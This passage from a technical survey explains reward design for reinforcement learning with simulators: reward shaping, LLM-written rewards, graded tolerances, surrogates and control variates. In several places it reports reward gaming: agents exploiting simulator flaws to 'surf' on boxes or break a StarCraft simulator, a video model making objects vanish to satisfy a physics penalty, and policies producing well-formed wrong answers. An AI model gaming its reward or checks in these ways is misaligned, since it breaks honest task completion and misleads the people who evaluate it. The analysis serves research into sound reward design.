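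Over a whole attempt, these extra rewards almost entirely cancel. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt started. The shaping therefore changes every policy's expected score from that start by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

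Suppose a robot has to reach a door, Φ is minus its distance from the door in metres, and γ is 0.99. Moving from 10 metres away to 9 earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09. Moving back earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90, or −0.891 after discounting. The two moves together earn 0.199. Standing still at 10 metres for the same two steps also earns 0.1 + 0.099 = 0.199, so the robot gains nothing by pacing back and forth. In StarCraft, a potential based on the enemies' remaining shields would take reward away whenever the shields recovered.

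The proof covers only extra rewards of this form. The penalties for effort and bouncing have a different form, so they can change which policy is best. A designer who wants to protect the motors may intend this change.

The proof also doesn't imply that learning will be faster. If GRPO scores each attempt only by its total reward, potential-based shaping has no effect when every attempt in a group starts from the same state, because it adds the same constant to every score and the group baseline removes it. Shaping can help algorithms that assign credit to individual steps.

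### Reward functions written by language models

Writing these formulas takes expertise and many trial runs, so researchers have tried having language models write them. In Eureka, a system from 2023, GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code. Eureka trained a policy with each one, then gave GPT-4 statistics on the separate reward terms so it could write better versions. By default, it ran five rounds of sixteen candidates. A good reward function doesn't have to resemble an expert's. Abuelsamen mentions one from Eureka that had a correlation of −0.26 with the human-written reward function but scored 1.45, on a scale where the human-written one scores 1.

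Eureka builds each round on the best candidate from the previous round, so it can get stuck. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps all the candidates in a tree. Its search can return to an earlier candidate or combine parts of several, and it balances developing the best candidates against trying neglected ones. With GPT-4o and 80 candidates per task, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 across seven tasks on the same kind of scale, compared with 2.00 for Eureka.

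More than half of RF-Agent's average comes from one cabinet task, where the human-written reward did little better than using the task's own success measure as the reward. Without that task, the averages are 1.34 and 1.19. Such searches also take a lot of compute, because every candidate reward needs its own training run.

A numerical score can miss a dragged leg, so ROOT also uses a model that compares video of the trained robot with the requested behaviour and describes what is wrong. ROOT keeps a tree of earlier candidates and what each one changed. On three difficult gaits, Sadikoglu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 51%, measured mainly from the pattern of foot contacts. Accuracy fell to 11% without this history, and to 2% without either the history or the video feedback.

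Human raters preferred ROOT's gaits to those of the other methods in 51 to 63% of comparisons, a modest advantage. Video models can rate gaits inaccurately. Three of them gave a competing method's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, although its measured accuracy was 0%.

*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model divide a task into stages before it writes the reward. With video feedback, the resulting policies succeeded in 93.7% of attempts on four object-handling tasks, more than policies trained with expert-written rewards. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) first converts the physics engine's long lists of coordinates into events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. A language model can then write a reward for a goal described in terms of those events.

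### Why optimisation finds the simulator's errors

A simulator that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the design that optimisation selects. Suppose a simulator predicts how much each of 100 equally stiff brackets will bend, and its errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The predictions then differ only because of the errors, so the bracket that scores best is the one whose bending the simulator underestimates most. On average, the largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5s, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9s. If s is 0.1 mm, the best-scoring of 10,000 brackets will bend about 0.39 mm more than the simulator predicts.

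The effect is smaller when the designs differ in true quality. If that quality also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation t, the best-looking of 100 designs is overrated by about 2.5 × s²/√(s² + t²). This is 1.8s if t equals s, and 1.1s if t is twice s. Searching more designs still finds better ones on average, but it also increases the overrating.

Reinforcement learning can produce larger errors than this because it doesn't draw designs at random. Updates also reinforce attempts that scored well only because of a simulator error, so later attempts can concentrate where the simulator overestimates scores the most. For simulators learned from data, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against an adversary that searches for policies whose simulated score is far from their real one, instead of minimising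 the average prediction error.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained neural networks on 10,000 rows of data recorded from a walking four-legged robot, and the networks predicted other recordings accurately. They then trained policies in these learned simulators. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes under actual physics. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had never learned what leads to one. The policies also reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those a reference policy reached.

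Policies have exploited hand-written simulators too. Dharna and colleagues recount examples from 2019 and 2020. Agents playing hide-and-seek in MuJoCo used flaws in the simulation to "surf" on boxes, and StarCraft agents found a way to break the simulator itself after researchers closed the shield loophole.

### Narrowing the gap between simulation and reality

One standard remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength between training episodes. A trick that works only at one exact value of friction then fails in most episodes and earns little reward. The policy also has a better chance of working on the real robot if the robot's true parameters lie within the training range.

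Making a policy more robust can make it perform worse. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained for a single simulated track averaged 9.8 metres per second on it, while a policy trained on 46 km of randomised trails rode at 3.0 to 3.8 metres per second in the real world. The two policies are different and the researchers deliberately gave up speed for robustness, so they warn that the difference in speed doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

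Randomising parameters also can't cover an effect for which the simulator has no parameter. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares parameter randomisation with adding disturbances to the simulated joint torques, which can imitate many kinds of unmodelled force. In a simulated test of the sim-to-real gap, the success rate fell by 1.3 percentage points with torque disturbances and by 4.6% with randomised parameters. Policies from both methods walked on a real laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, policies from every training run with randomised parameters fell, while those trained with torque disturbances stayed upright.

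Published descriptions of randomisation aren't always reliable. Abuelsamen compared papers on robot hands with their released code and found one project whose joint noise was four times wider in the code than in the paper. In another, the paper described a random disturbance that the code set to zero.

*Calibration* adjusts the simulator's parameters until simulated movements match recordings from the real robot. The recordings must include the behaviour in question. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a failure with the humanoid robot Digit, whose original policy could not walk backwards on the real robot. The recordings therefore contained no valid backward walking, and the method found no parameters that reproduced the robot's falls.

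A designer can also test the policy in a second engine with a different contact model. When Zhou and colleagues placed the same can at 300 positions in the same basket, it was thrown out in 91% of cases in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. A disagreement this large points to a fault without a test on a real robot, though it doesn't show which engine is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the simulation is correct, since both engines may treat soft objects as rigid or use the same wrong mass.

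Walking policies now often transfer well from simulation to real robots. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot in simulation and used it on the real robot without further training. It followed speed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller. *Booster Lab* (2026) found that a humanoid's hip and knee movements had similar shapes in simulation and reality when walking at 0.6 metres per second and when running at 2.0.

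Zhou and colleagues recently compared simulated and real performance at handling objects using RoboDojo, a benchmark with both kinds of task. Across eight models, they report a rank correlation of 0.81 between simulated and real success rates, so the simulator ranked the models roughly correctly, though its success rates could still all be too high. The correlation could also be lower among policies that reinforcement learning had optimised for the simulated score.

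## Graded rewards and tolerances for numerical results

A simulator returns numbers with many digits, and the policy's answer will almost never match all of them. The designer must therefore choose a tolerance, within which an answer counts as correct, or a graded score that falls as the error grows.

### Three ways to score one prediction

Suppose a simulated cart reaches 5.0 metres per second and the policy predicts 5.2. The relative error is 0.2/5.0 = 4%, so the prediction gets a reward of 1 under a 5% tolerance and 0 under a 1% tolerance. One graded reward is exp(−e/T), where e is the relative error and T determines how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. With T = 0.05, the reward is exp(−0.04/0.05) = 0.45.

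The table shows four predictions for the same cart, with the reward each one earns and its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Prediction | Error | 5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.02 | 0.4% | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.73) | 0.92 (+1.52) |
| 5.2 | 4% | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.45 (+0.27) |
| 6.0 | 20% | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.02 (−0.87) |
| 10.0 | 100% | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.00 (−0.92) |

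Answers of 5.02 and 5.2 get the same reward under the 5% tolerance, as do 5.2 and 10 under the 1% tolerance. The exponential score ranks all four answers.

The choice of reward matters most when the policy is still weak. If the four predictions are 6, 7, 8 and 10, both tolerances give every attempt a 0 and there is no update. The exponential reward gives 6 a score of only 0.018 and the other three almost nothing. As with the share of tests passed, GRPO magnifies this small difference. The prediction of 6 is 20% off, yet it gets an advantage of +1.73, as large as that of the only success under the 1% tolerance. Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of only +0.014.

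A relative tolerance becomes too strict when the true value is close to zero. If the cart moves at 0.01 metres per second, a 5% tolerance allows an error of only 0.0005 metres per second, so the designer needs an absolute tolerance instead.

### A tolerance that is itself uncertain

The exponential score may look arbitrary, but *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* derives it from an ordinary pass/fail test. An attempt with error e passes if e is no larger than the tolerance ε. Suppose the designer doesn't know the right tolerance and treats ε as random, with an exponential distribution whose mean is T. The chance of passing is then the chance that ε is at least e:

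P(ε ≥ e) = ∫ₑ^∞ (1/T) exp(−ε/T) dε = exp(−e/T).

A score of 0.45 therefore means that the prediction of 5.2 would pass 45% of such tests, where T is the average tolerance. As T approaches zero, only an exact answer receives any reward, and as T grows, every answer receives nearly the full reward.

The paper uses this distribution because it has the highest entropy of all distributions over non-negative numbers with a given mean, so it assumes as little as possible beyond that mean. Other beliefs about the tolerance lead to other scores. For example, if every tolerance from 0 to 10% is equally likely, the score falls linearly as the error grows, and an error of 4% earns 0.6.

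*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025), a study of models that read values from charts, uses a quadratic reward curve that falls to zero at an error of 2%, a limit calibrated to human readers. The curve is nearly flat for tiny errors and steep near the limit, so a model gains little by making a good reading perfect. A score that decays exponentially with error is steepest at zero error, which suits tasks where extra accuracy is always useful.

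### Training a model to write equation solvers

In the same verifiable-physics study, the policy writes programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or water height vary over space and time. Most of these equations can't be solved exactly, so the programs compute approximate solutions on a grid. A program can run without errors and return plausible numbers even when its solution is unstable or badly smeared out.

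The researchers first trained open coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to imitate 2,048 examples drawn from 71 standard numerical methods. They then used GRPO, with eight programs per task, on eight families of equations. The oracle runs each program on hidden cases and multiplies three factors:

reward = V × exp(−e/0.05) × exp(−d/2).

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape, and 0 otherwise. The error e is the solution's distance from a hidden reference solution, relative to the size of the reference.

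The last factor measures how closely the solution satisfies the equation. An exact solution leaves zero when substituted into the equation, and the amount an approximate solution leaves is its *residual*. The reference solution also has a small residual because it was computed on a grid. The researchers therefore define d as the relative difference between the two residuals, so that a program gains nothing by getting a smaller residual than the reference. A solution with an error of 1% and a residual 50% above the reference's earns 1 × 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64.

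Multiplying the factors prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. For example, a program that returns zero everywhere exactly solves the source-free heat equation, with a residual of zero, but ignores the starting temperature. V is 1 and the last factor is exp(−0.5) = 0.61, but the error is 100%, so the accuracy factor is exp(−20) and the reward is practically zero. Averaging the three factors instead would give this program a reward of 0.54.

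The accuracy factor is also tiny for programs with large errors. At an error of 80%, it is about one ten-millionth. Most programs from an untrained model would earn 0 or almost nothing, which is one reason for the imitation stage.

### What the accuracy term added

In evaluation, a program succeeds on a case if it is valid and its error is at most 1%. The researchers sampled eight programs for each equation. The table compares three rewards for the 7-billion-parameter model, on the eight families used in training and on ten equations not used in training. "One program" is the average success rate of a single program, and "any of eight" is the share of cases that at least one of the eight solved.

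| Reward | Training equations, one program | Training equations, any of eight | New equations, one program | New equations, any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity only | 58% | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Validity × accuracy | 71% | 84% | 10% | 33% |
| All three factors | 68% | 83% | 11% | 57% |

Adding the accuracy factor helped in every column, but the samples are small. There were eight programs for each of eight equations, or 64 in total, so the rise from 58% to 71% corresponds to about eight more successful programs. The drop from 71% to 68% is too small to suggest that the residual factor did harm. That factor may have helped on new equations, where the last column rises from 33% to 57%, but with only ten equations, a few can account for most of the rise.

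The experiment also doesn't show whether a graded score is better than a tolerance. The baseline rewarded any program that ran, however inaccurate its solution. A pass/fail test with a 1% tolerance would have been a closer comparison, and it might have produced part of the gain.

On the training equations, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate with a single program rose from 0% to 68%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's reached 89%. Much larger models that received only the prompt did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) solved 24%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 23%, and Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, 12%. The small models had been trained on these equations and had been shown example solvers for them, while the large ones had to write a program without running or debugging it. The comparison shows how much specialised training can add on a narrow task, but it is weak evidence of which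 model is better at numerical programming in general.

### Uneven transfer to new equations

Results on the ten new equations give a better idea of what the models learned. For the 7-billion-parameter model, at least one of eight programs succeeded in 28% of cases after the imitation stage and in 57% after reinforcement learning. The gains came mainly from equations whose parts resemble those in training. On one that combines the transport of a substance with diffusion and a chemical reaction, the success rate rose from 0 to 100%. The trained model's program added the diffusion and reaction terms to a transport scheme like the one it used for a training equation. The success rate also rose from 0 to 100% on the heat equation, which is a training equation with the reaction term removed.

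On other equations, performance stayed the same or fell. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model had solved 56% of the cases for the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and the final model solved none. This loss had already occurred after the imitation stage, so reinforcement learning didn't cause it, but didn't reverse it either.

Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's single-program success rate on the new equations from 14% to 21%, but the share solved by at least one of eight programs fell from 60% to 50%. On two-dimensional transport, that share fell from 100% to 0%. The model became more reliable on some equations but stopped producing the occasional correct program for others.

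### Rewards from a physical law

A designer can also score an attempt against a physical law without comparing it to a particular solution. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, did this for a model that generates short videos of objects falling, flying through the air or sliding on ramps. In all these motions, the acceleration is constant, so the velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next:

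v(t+1) − 2v(t) + v(t−1) = 0.

Velocities of 1, 2 and 3 satisfy this constraint, since 3 − 2 × 2 + 1 = 0. Velocities of 1, 2 and 4 give 4 − 2 × 2 + 1 = 1, and the training penalises that remainder. A separate neural network estimates the velocities from how far each part of the image moves between frames.

A stationary object or an empty scene also satisfies the law. When Le and colleagues trained with this penalty alone, the model made some objects vanish. They therefore added a second penalty that compares the visual features of the generated video with those of a simulated video of the same scene, so a missing object increases the penalty. They call it mass conservation, although it doesn't estimate any mass.

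| Training | Acceleration error | Average improvement over five measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.32 | – |
| Law only | 2.53 | 8.10% |
| Mass term only | 3.33 | 0.25% |
| Both | 3.04 | 9.75% |

The version that makes objects vanish has the lowest acceleration error of the four. Acceleration error is close to what the model was trained to reduce, so it can't reveal the shortcut. The objects can't have vanished in every case, though, because their outlines also overlapped with the true ones better than the starting model's did.

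An object that falls at half the normal acceleration, or accelerates upwards, also satisfies the law perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* excludes such answers by comparing them with a reference solution, but this requires a reference for every task. Le and colleagues also needed simulated videos for their second term, so their reward doesn't depend on the law alone.

### Scoring a decision against the optimal plan

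In a sequence of decisions, the quality of one step depends on what happens later. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) trains a language model to run the cooling of a simulated office building in Tokyo. Each hour, the model sets a heat pump to zero, one third, two thirds or full power. The pump can chill a tank of water for later use, so the model should run it when electricity is clean but leave room in the tank if cleaner hours are coming.

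They computed the value of every possible action by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end:

1. For the last hour, compute the cost of each action at each storage level. The cost consists of carbon emissions and a large penalty for unmet cooling demand, minus a credit for cold water left in the tank.
2. Move back one hour. The total cost of an action is now its cost in that hour plus the lowest total cost achievable from the storage level it leads to.
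3. Repeat until the first hour.

The *regret* of an action is the difference between its total cost and that of the best action. Shioda and colleagues' reward can be written as

reward(a) = exp(−regret(a)/0.05) / Σ exp(−regret/0.05),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. This is the exponential score again, rescaled so that the rewards for one decision add up to 1. If the four actions have regrets of 0, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, they earn 0.55, 0.37, 0.07 and almost nothing. A pass/fail reward for the best action would give the second one a 0, although it is nearly as good. If all four are equally good, each earns 0.25 and there is no update, which is right because the choice doesn't matter.

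The training used only 30 prompts, one for each working hour of three days in April 2025. Over three test days in May, emissions fell from 70.5 to 61.2 kg of CO₂, close to the optimum of 60.8. Without storage, emissions would have been 85.9 kg. GPT-5 reached 60.9 kg with no training on the task. These results compare controllers, so they don't show how much the credit for near-optimal actions contributed.

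Training seems to have made the model choose well more consistently without teaching it a new strategy. When the researchers drew ten responses for each hour and picked the optimal action whenever it appeared, the model produced the same schedule before and after training. Most of the gain carried over to a larger cooling system with a different electricity supply, where emissions fell from 85.1 to 76.4 kg, close to the optimum of 74.5. On a household battery with solar panels, the cost fell from 218 to 194 yen, still far from the optimum of 152. The model filled the battery too early and left too little room for free solar power at midday.

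The reward also didn't account for forecast errors, because dynamic programming assumed that the forecasts were exact. In a test where the demand forecasts were about 5 to 12% too low, the trained model's reasoning still treated the forecast as exact, even though the prompt included a warning about the error. Shioda and colleagues suggest scoring each action against many possible demand curves, which would reward leaving a safety margin. All this depends on the problem being small enough for a computer to evaluate every possibility. This problem has only four actions and a single storage level to track, but most engineering tasks are too large.

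### When partial credit helps

Fang, Zha and Di (2025) compared graded and pass/fail rewards more directly in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*. They trained language models to predict how long a disruption to New York's public transport would last from the text of service alerts. A pass/fail reward made training unstable and worsened the predictions. Partial credit within a tolerance worked better, and the share of predictions within five minutes of the recorded duration was 35% higher, in relative terms, than for the strongest baseline. Conventional regression models still had a lower average error.

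Those two results are compatible because different scores favour different predictions when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a disruption has a 60% chance of lasting 10 minutes and a 40% chance of lasting an hour. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 30 minutes, which will be wrong by at least 20 minutes. A reward for landing within five minutes favours a guess of 10 minutes. The designer has to decide which kind of prediction is more useful.

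Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, found the opposite for olympiad physics problems. A pass/fail reward with a 1% tolerance beat a reward with partial credit on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9 points, and tied on the fourth. But Yang gave partial credit for the answer's format, consistent units, well-formed symbols and respect for conservation laws, not for closeness to the right number. According to Yang, such terms mainly change how wrong answers rank against each other, so the policy learns to produce well-formed wrong answers.

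The two studies tested different kinds of partial credit, and neither shows that graded rewards are good or bad in general. Their value depends on whether a higher score reliably means a more useful answer. Verma makes a similar point by comparing how easily a policy can game different scores. When the task is to outline an object in an image, the overlap between the predicted and true regions measures almost exactly what is wanted. In mathematics, rewarding closeness can reward "a wrong process that lands near the number". A count of 1,023 where the answer is 1,024 probably comes from a faulty argument, whereas a speed of 5.02 instead of 5.0 may be accurate enough for any practical purpose.

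*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study of instructions with several requirements, quantifies how much partial credit distorts the reward. Its *relaxation gap* is the credit an attempt receives beyond what it would earn under a strict pass/fail rule, and it is largest for near misses. An answer that meets two of three requirements has a gap of 2/3. If the judge of each requirement is perfect, the average squared error of this reward is (2/3)² = 0.44. A single overall judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers has an average squared error of 0.30, so the strict rule is more accurate here despite its noise. For an answer that meets only one of the three requirements, partial credit is more accurate, with an error of (1/3)² = 0.11.

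Dash and colleagues argue that partial credit helps because averaging several noisy judgments reduces the noise. This reasoning doesn't apply to a simulator that gives the same result every time, since it has no noise to average out. For such a simulator, the main benefit of a graded score is that it still gives a signal when every attempt would fail a strict test.

Some near misses are worthless, however. If a bracket may bend by at most 2 mm, one that bends by 2.05 mm fails, although an exponential score with T = 0.05 would give it 0.61 for exceeding the limit by 2.5%. The designer can make the limit a pass/fail factor, like V in the solver study, and grade only qualities that vary by degree, such as the bracket's weight. A policy that can't yet meet the limit then gets no learning signal, so it first needs examples to imitate or an easier limit.

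## Cheaper substitutes for costly simulator calls

Every attempt in a training run needs a verdict, so the time and compute used by simulator calls add up quickly. A modest run of 200 steps, with 32 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, needs 200 × 32 × 8 = 51,200 verdicts.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) gives solve times for parts of very different difficulty. The easiest is a holed plate that deforms in proportion to its load. The others come from a stent, a metal mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. A crown is one bend in the stent's zigzag struts.

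| Simulation | One solve | 51,200 solves, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Plate with a hole | Under 1 second | Up to 14 hours |
| One crown, deforming permanently | 1 to 2 minutes | 36 to 71 days |
| Whole stent, expansion only | About 2 hours | About 12 years |
| Whole stent, with crimping and damage | 17 to 39 hours | 99 to 228 years |

Running simulations in parallel saves time. With enough software licences, a hundred computers would finish the two-hour stent simulations in about 43 days. Starostina and colleagues shared their licences and could rarely run two stent simulations at once.

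They avoided the problem by using an existing OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, instead of training one. With a limit of 15 stent simulations, the model analyzed the detailed results of each and lowered a measure of the strain in the crowns by 32%. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of times more evaluations, so most of them have to come from a substitute that takes less compute.

The two-hour simulation is already a substitute for a more detailed one, and it saves computation by leaving out how the stent is crimped onto the balloon and how its metal gets damaged. One of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs had 25% less strain than the original in this simulation and 14% less in the more detailed one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but we should expect improvements to shrink somewhat in the detailed simulation when a search has selected designs for their score in the simpler one.

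### Surrogates and their training data

A *surrogate* is a fast model that stands in for a slow simulator. To build one, an engineer runs the simulator on a set of inputs, records the outputs and fits a neural network or another regression model to them. A surrogate for a bracket might take the bracket's dimensions and return how much it bends.

Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) point out in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* that when a policy acts repeatedly, the surrogate must produce the next state after every action, not just a final score. That state must include all the information the policy uses to choose its next action. If the simulator is random, the surrogate should be random too.

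They describe two ways to obtain the surrogate's training data. The engineer can build the surrogate first, from chosen inputs, or can train a policy in the real simulator and fit the surrogate to the data that policy generated. The second way makes the surrogate accurate in the situations the policy reaches, and it is most useful for retraining the policy later.

Ghasemloo and colleagues tried the second way on a simulated call centre, where every half hour the policy decides which staff answer calls and which do paperwork. Training directly in the simulator took about 80 runs, or 116 seconds. With the surrogate, a new policy needed 10 seconds of training and fewer than five simulator runs, plus 27 seconds to fit the surrogate. They put the saving at about fourfold, but judging by these times, it seems closer to threefold.

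Neither figure includes the surrogate's training data, which came from 200 simulated runs. Direct training needed fewer than half as many, so using the surrogate would take longer for a designer who wants only one policy. The surrogate saves time when the designer changes the reward. It doesn't need refitting, because it predicts waiting times and workloads, and a program can compute any new reward from those. After one such change, retraining took 90 seconds with the surrogate and 208 seconds without it.

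*Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli, 2025) compares samples spread evenly over all possible states with samples of the states that various policies reached. The comparison covers four control tasks, with 100,000 samples each time. The table gives the average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the mean, and negative for anything worse.

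| Task | Evenly spread samples | Recorded from policies |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| MountainCar | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Ant | −4.87 | 0.61 |
| HalfCheetah | −19.85 | 0.55 |

CartPole has only four state variables and MountainCar two, so 100,000 samples cover every combination well. The simulated bodies in Ant and HalfCheetah have many more, and most combinations of their joint angles and speeds never occur in practice, so most evenly spread samples are wasted.

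The best data overall came from a mixture of three policies: one acting at random, one skilled at the task, and one trained to visit as many different states as possible. This makes sense for reinforcement learning, because a policy starts out acting almost at random and ends up skilled. A surrogate trained only on skilled behaviour would be unreliable for most of the run. But Cestero and colleagues measured only prediction accuracy and didn't train new policies in their surrogates.

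### When to go back to the real simulator

A surrogate can be accurate on all its training data and still fail badly just outside it. Suppose the simulator calculates that a bracket 5 mm thick bends by 0.51 mm and one 4 mm thick bends by 1 mm. A surrogate that draws a straight line through these points predicts that a 2 mm bracket will bend by 1.98 mm, just within a limit of 2 mm. But bending grows with the inverse cube of the thickness, so the bracket actually bends by 8 mm. A policy rewarded for saving material will move towards these thin brackets.

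The usual remedy is to run the real simulator on some of the policy's new designs and refit the surrogate. *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment* (Agrawal and McComb, 2024) describes an earlier method that first trains a policy on data that takes little compute to generate. The policy's preferred designs then determine where to run the compute-intensive simulator, and the rest of training uses a surrogate fitted to both kinds of data.

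Surrogates that predict one step at a time also accumulate errors, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. These small errors carry the simulation into states that were not in the surrogate's training data. *Model-Agnostic Knowledge Guided Correction for Improved Neural Surrogate Rollout* (Srikishan, O'Malley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HyPER, a system in which a small decision model uses the current state at each step to select whether the surrogate or the real simulator computes the next one.

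Reinforcement learning trains the decision model. The reward rises as the prediction error falls below the error from calling the simulator equally often at random moments, with a penalty for calling it more or less often than the designer wants. Srikishan and colleagues set the target at 30% of steps. Their main test was a simulated fluid carrying particles around a closed box. In a harder version, the top of the box let fluid escape for a few steps, a condition absent from the surrogate's training data. The table gives the total squared error over 20 steps.

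| Method | Closed box | Top opens briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 0.312 | 1.84 |
| Simulator called at random moments | 0.186 | 0.865 |
| Simulator called by the learned rule | 0.164 | 0.527 |

In the closed box, most of the improvement came from using the simulator at all, and the learned rule for when to call it beat random timing in only 57% of cases. Timing mattered much more when the top of the box opened, because the surrogate's errors were concentrated around that moment. However, the decision model had trained on 400 examples of this change, so the test doesn't show that it would recognise an unfamiliar change.

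These experiments measured prediction error and didn't train a policy on the results. The possible time saving is also limited. If the simulator still computes 30% of the steps, the 12 years of stent simulations would take about three and a half years.

### Correcting a costly estimate with cheap samples

A surrogate's errors carry over into the reward. A *control variate* instead uses a fast simulator only to reduce noise in the result, while the slow simulator still determines its average.

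Suppose a designer wants to know a policy's average score but can run the full simulator on only four attempts, which average 6.0. A substitute simulator gives the same four attempts an average of 8.0 and thousands of other attempts by the same policy an average of 7.5. The four attempts were therefore better than usual by 0.5 on the substitute's scale. If a difference of 1 on that scale typically corresponds to 0.8 on the full simulator's, the corrected estimate is 6.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 5.6. The substitute's scores are much too high, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because only the difference between 8.0 and 7.5 enters the calculation.

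In general, let X be an attempt's costly result, Y the cheap result for the same attempt, and μ the cheap simulator's average over all the attempts the policy might make. The corrected result is

Z = X + c × (Y − μ),

where c is a fixed number, −0.8 in the example. The average of Y is μ by definition, so the correction averages zero and E[Z] = E[X]. The estimate is therefore unbiased however wrong the cheap simulator is.

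The choice of c affects only the variance, which is

Var(Z) = Var(X) + 2c × Cov(X, Y) + c² × Var(Y).

This is smallest at c = −Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y). Substituting that value gives

Var(Z) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(X),

where ρ is the correlation between the costly and cheap results. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 1 − 0.81 = 19% of its original value. The designer gets the same precision from 19 costly simulations as from 100 uncorrected ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 75 would still be necessary.

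The 19% figure assumes that the fast simulations take no time. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for dividing simulation time between the two simulators. If a slow simulation takes w times as long as a fast one, the best number of fast simulations for each slow one is √(w × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)). For a two-hour simulation, a one-minute substitute and a correlation ρ of 0.9, this is about 23. Reaching a given precision then takes 27% of the time it would take with slow simulations alone. If the substitute is only ten times faster, it takes 52%.

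### Control variates in training

*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the REINFORCE algorithm. Here X consists of the log-probabilities of an attempt's actions, weighted by the rewards that followed them, and the gradient of X gives the update.

The correction works only if X and Y are correlated, so each attempt in the original simulator needs a matching one in the substitute. Both attempts start from the same state and use the same random numbers to choose actions. The substitute must therefore be able to start from any given state. The researchers left out the Ant task because they couldn't reliably reset the contact forces it depends on.

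The experiments used three simulated walking and running tasks. The standard version of each task served as the cheap simulator, and a version with altered gravity or friction served as the costly one. Each update used 100 costly steps and up to 100 times as many cheap ones. On two of the tasks, the method beat training on costly data alone in all eight settings where gravity or friction changed by a factor of two or less. When gravity increased fivefold in one of these tasks, the correlation fell to almost zero and the benefit disappeared.

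On the third task, HalfCheetah, policies trained only on data from the substitute simulator tended to do worse than those trained on the few samples from the original simulator. The control variate made little difference either way for changes of up to a factor of two. Both simulators ran on the same physics engine, so the experiments measured how many original-simulator samples the method saves, but not how much time.

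In one test, the substitute reward was the exact negative of the real one. A policy trained on the substitute alone learned to end each attempt as quickly as possible. Using it as a control variate still beat training on the real reward alone, because reversing the sign of c makes a reversed reward as informative as a correct one. In the worked example, the substitute averages would be −8.0 and −7.5, c would be +0.8, and the corrected estimate would again be 6.0 − 0.4 = 5.6. A substitute that had no correlation with the real reward would be useless.

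An early attempt to use the method with PPO, the more widely used algorithm, sometimes did worse than PPO alone. One reason is that the algorithm has to estimate c from a few costly samples. Suppose X and Y have equal variance and a correlation of only 0.2. The best c is −0.2, which lowers the variance to 96% of its original value. If the algorithm estimates −0.9 instead, the variance rises to 145%.

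In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, the algorithm therefore applies the correction only if the correlation is distinguishable from zero and the correction lowers the variance in the current samples. Otherwise, it sets c to zero and performs an ordinary PPO update. In versions without these checks, the correction increased the variance in most iterations, sometimes more than a thousandfold.

The new version also restarts the matching substitute simulations at short intervals from states recorded in the original simulations, so that the two don't drift apart. The estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because the additional substitute simulations that determine μ run without restarts. Their average can differ from that of the matched ones, so the correction may no longer average zero.

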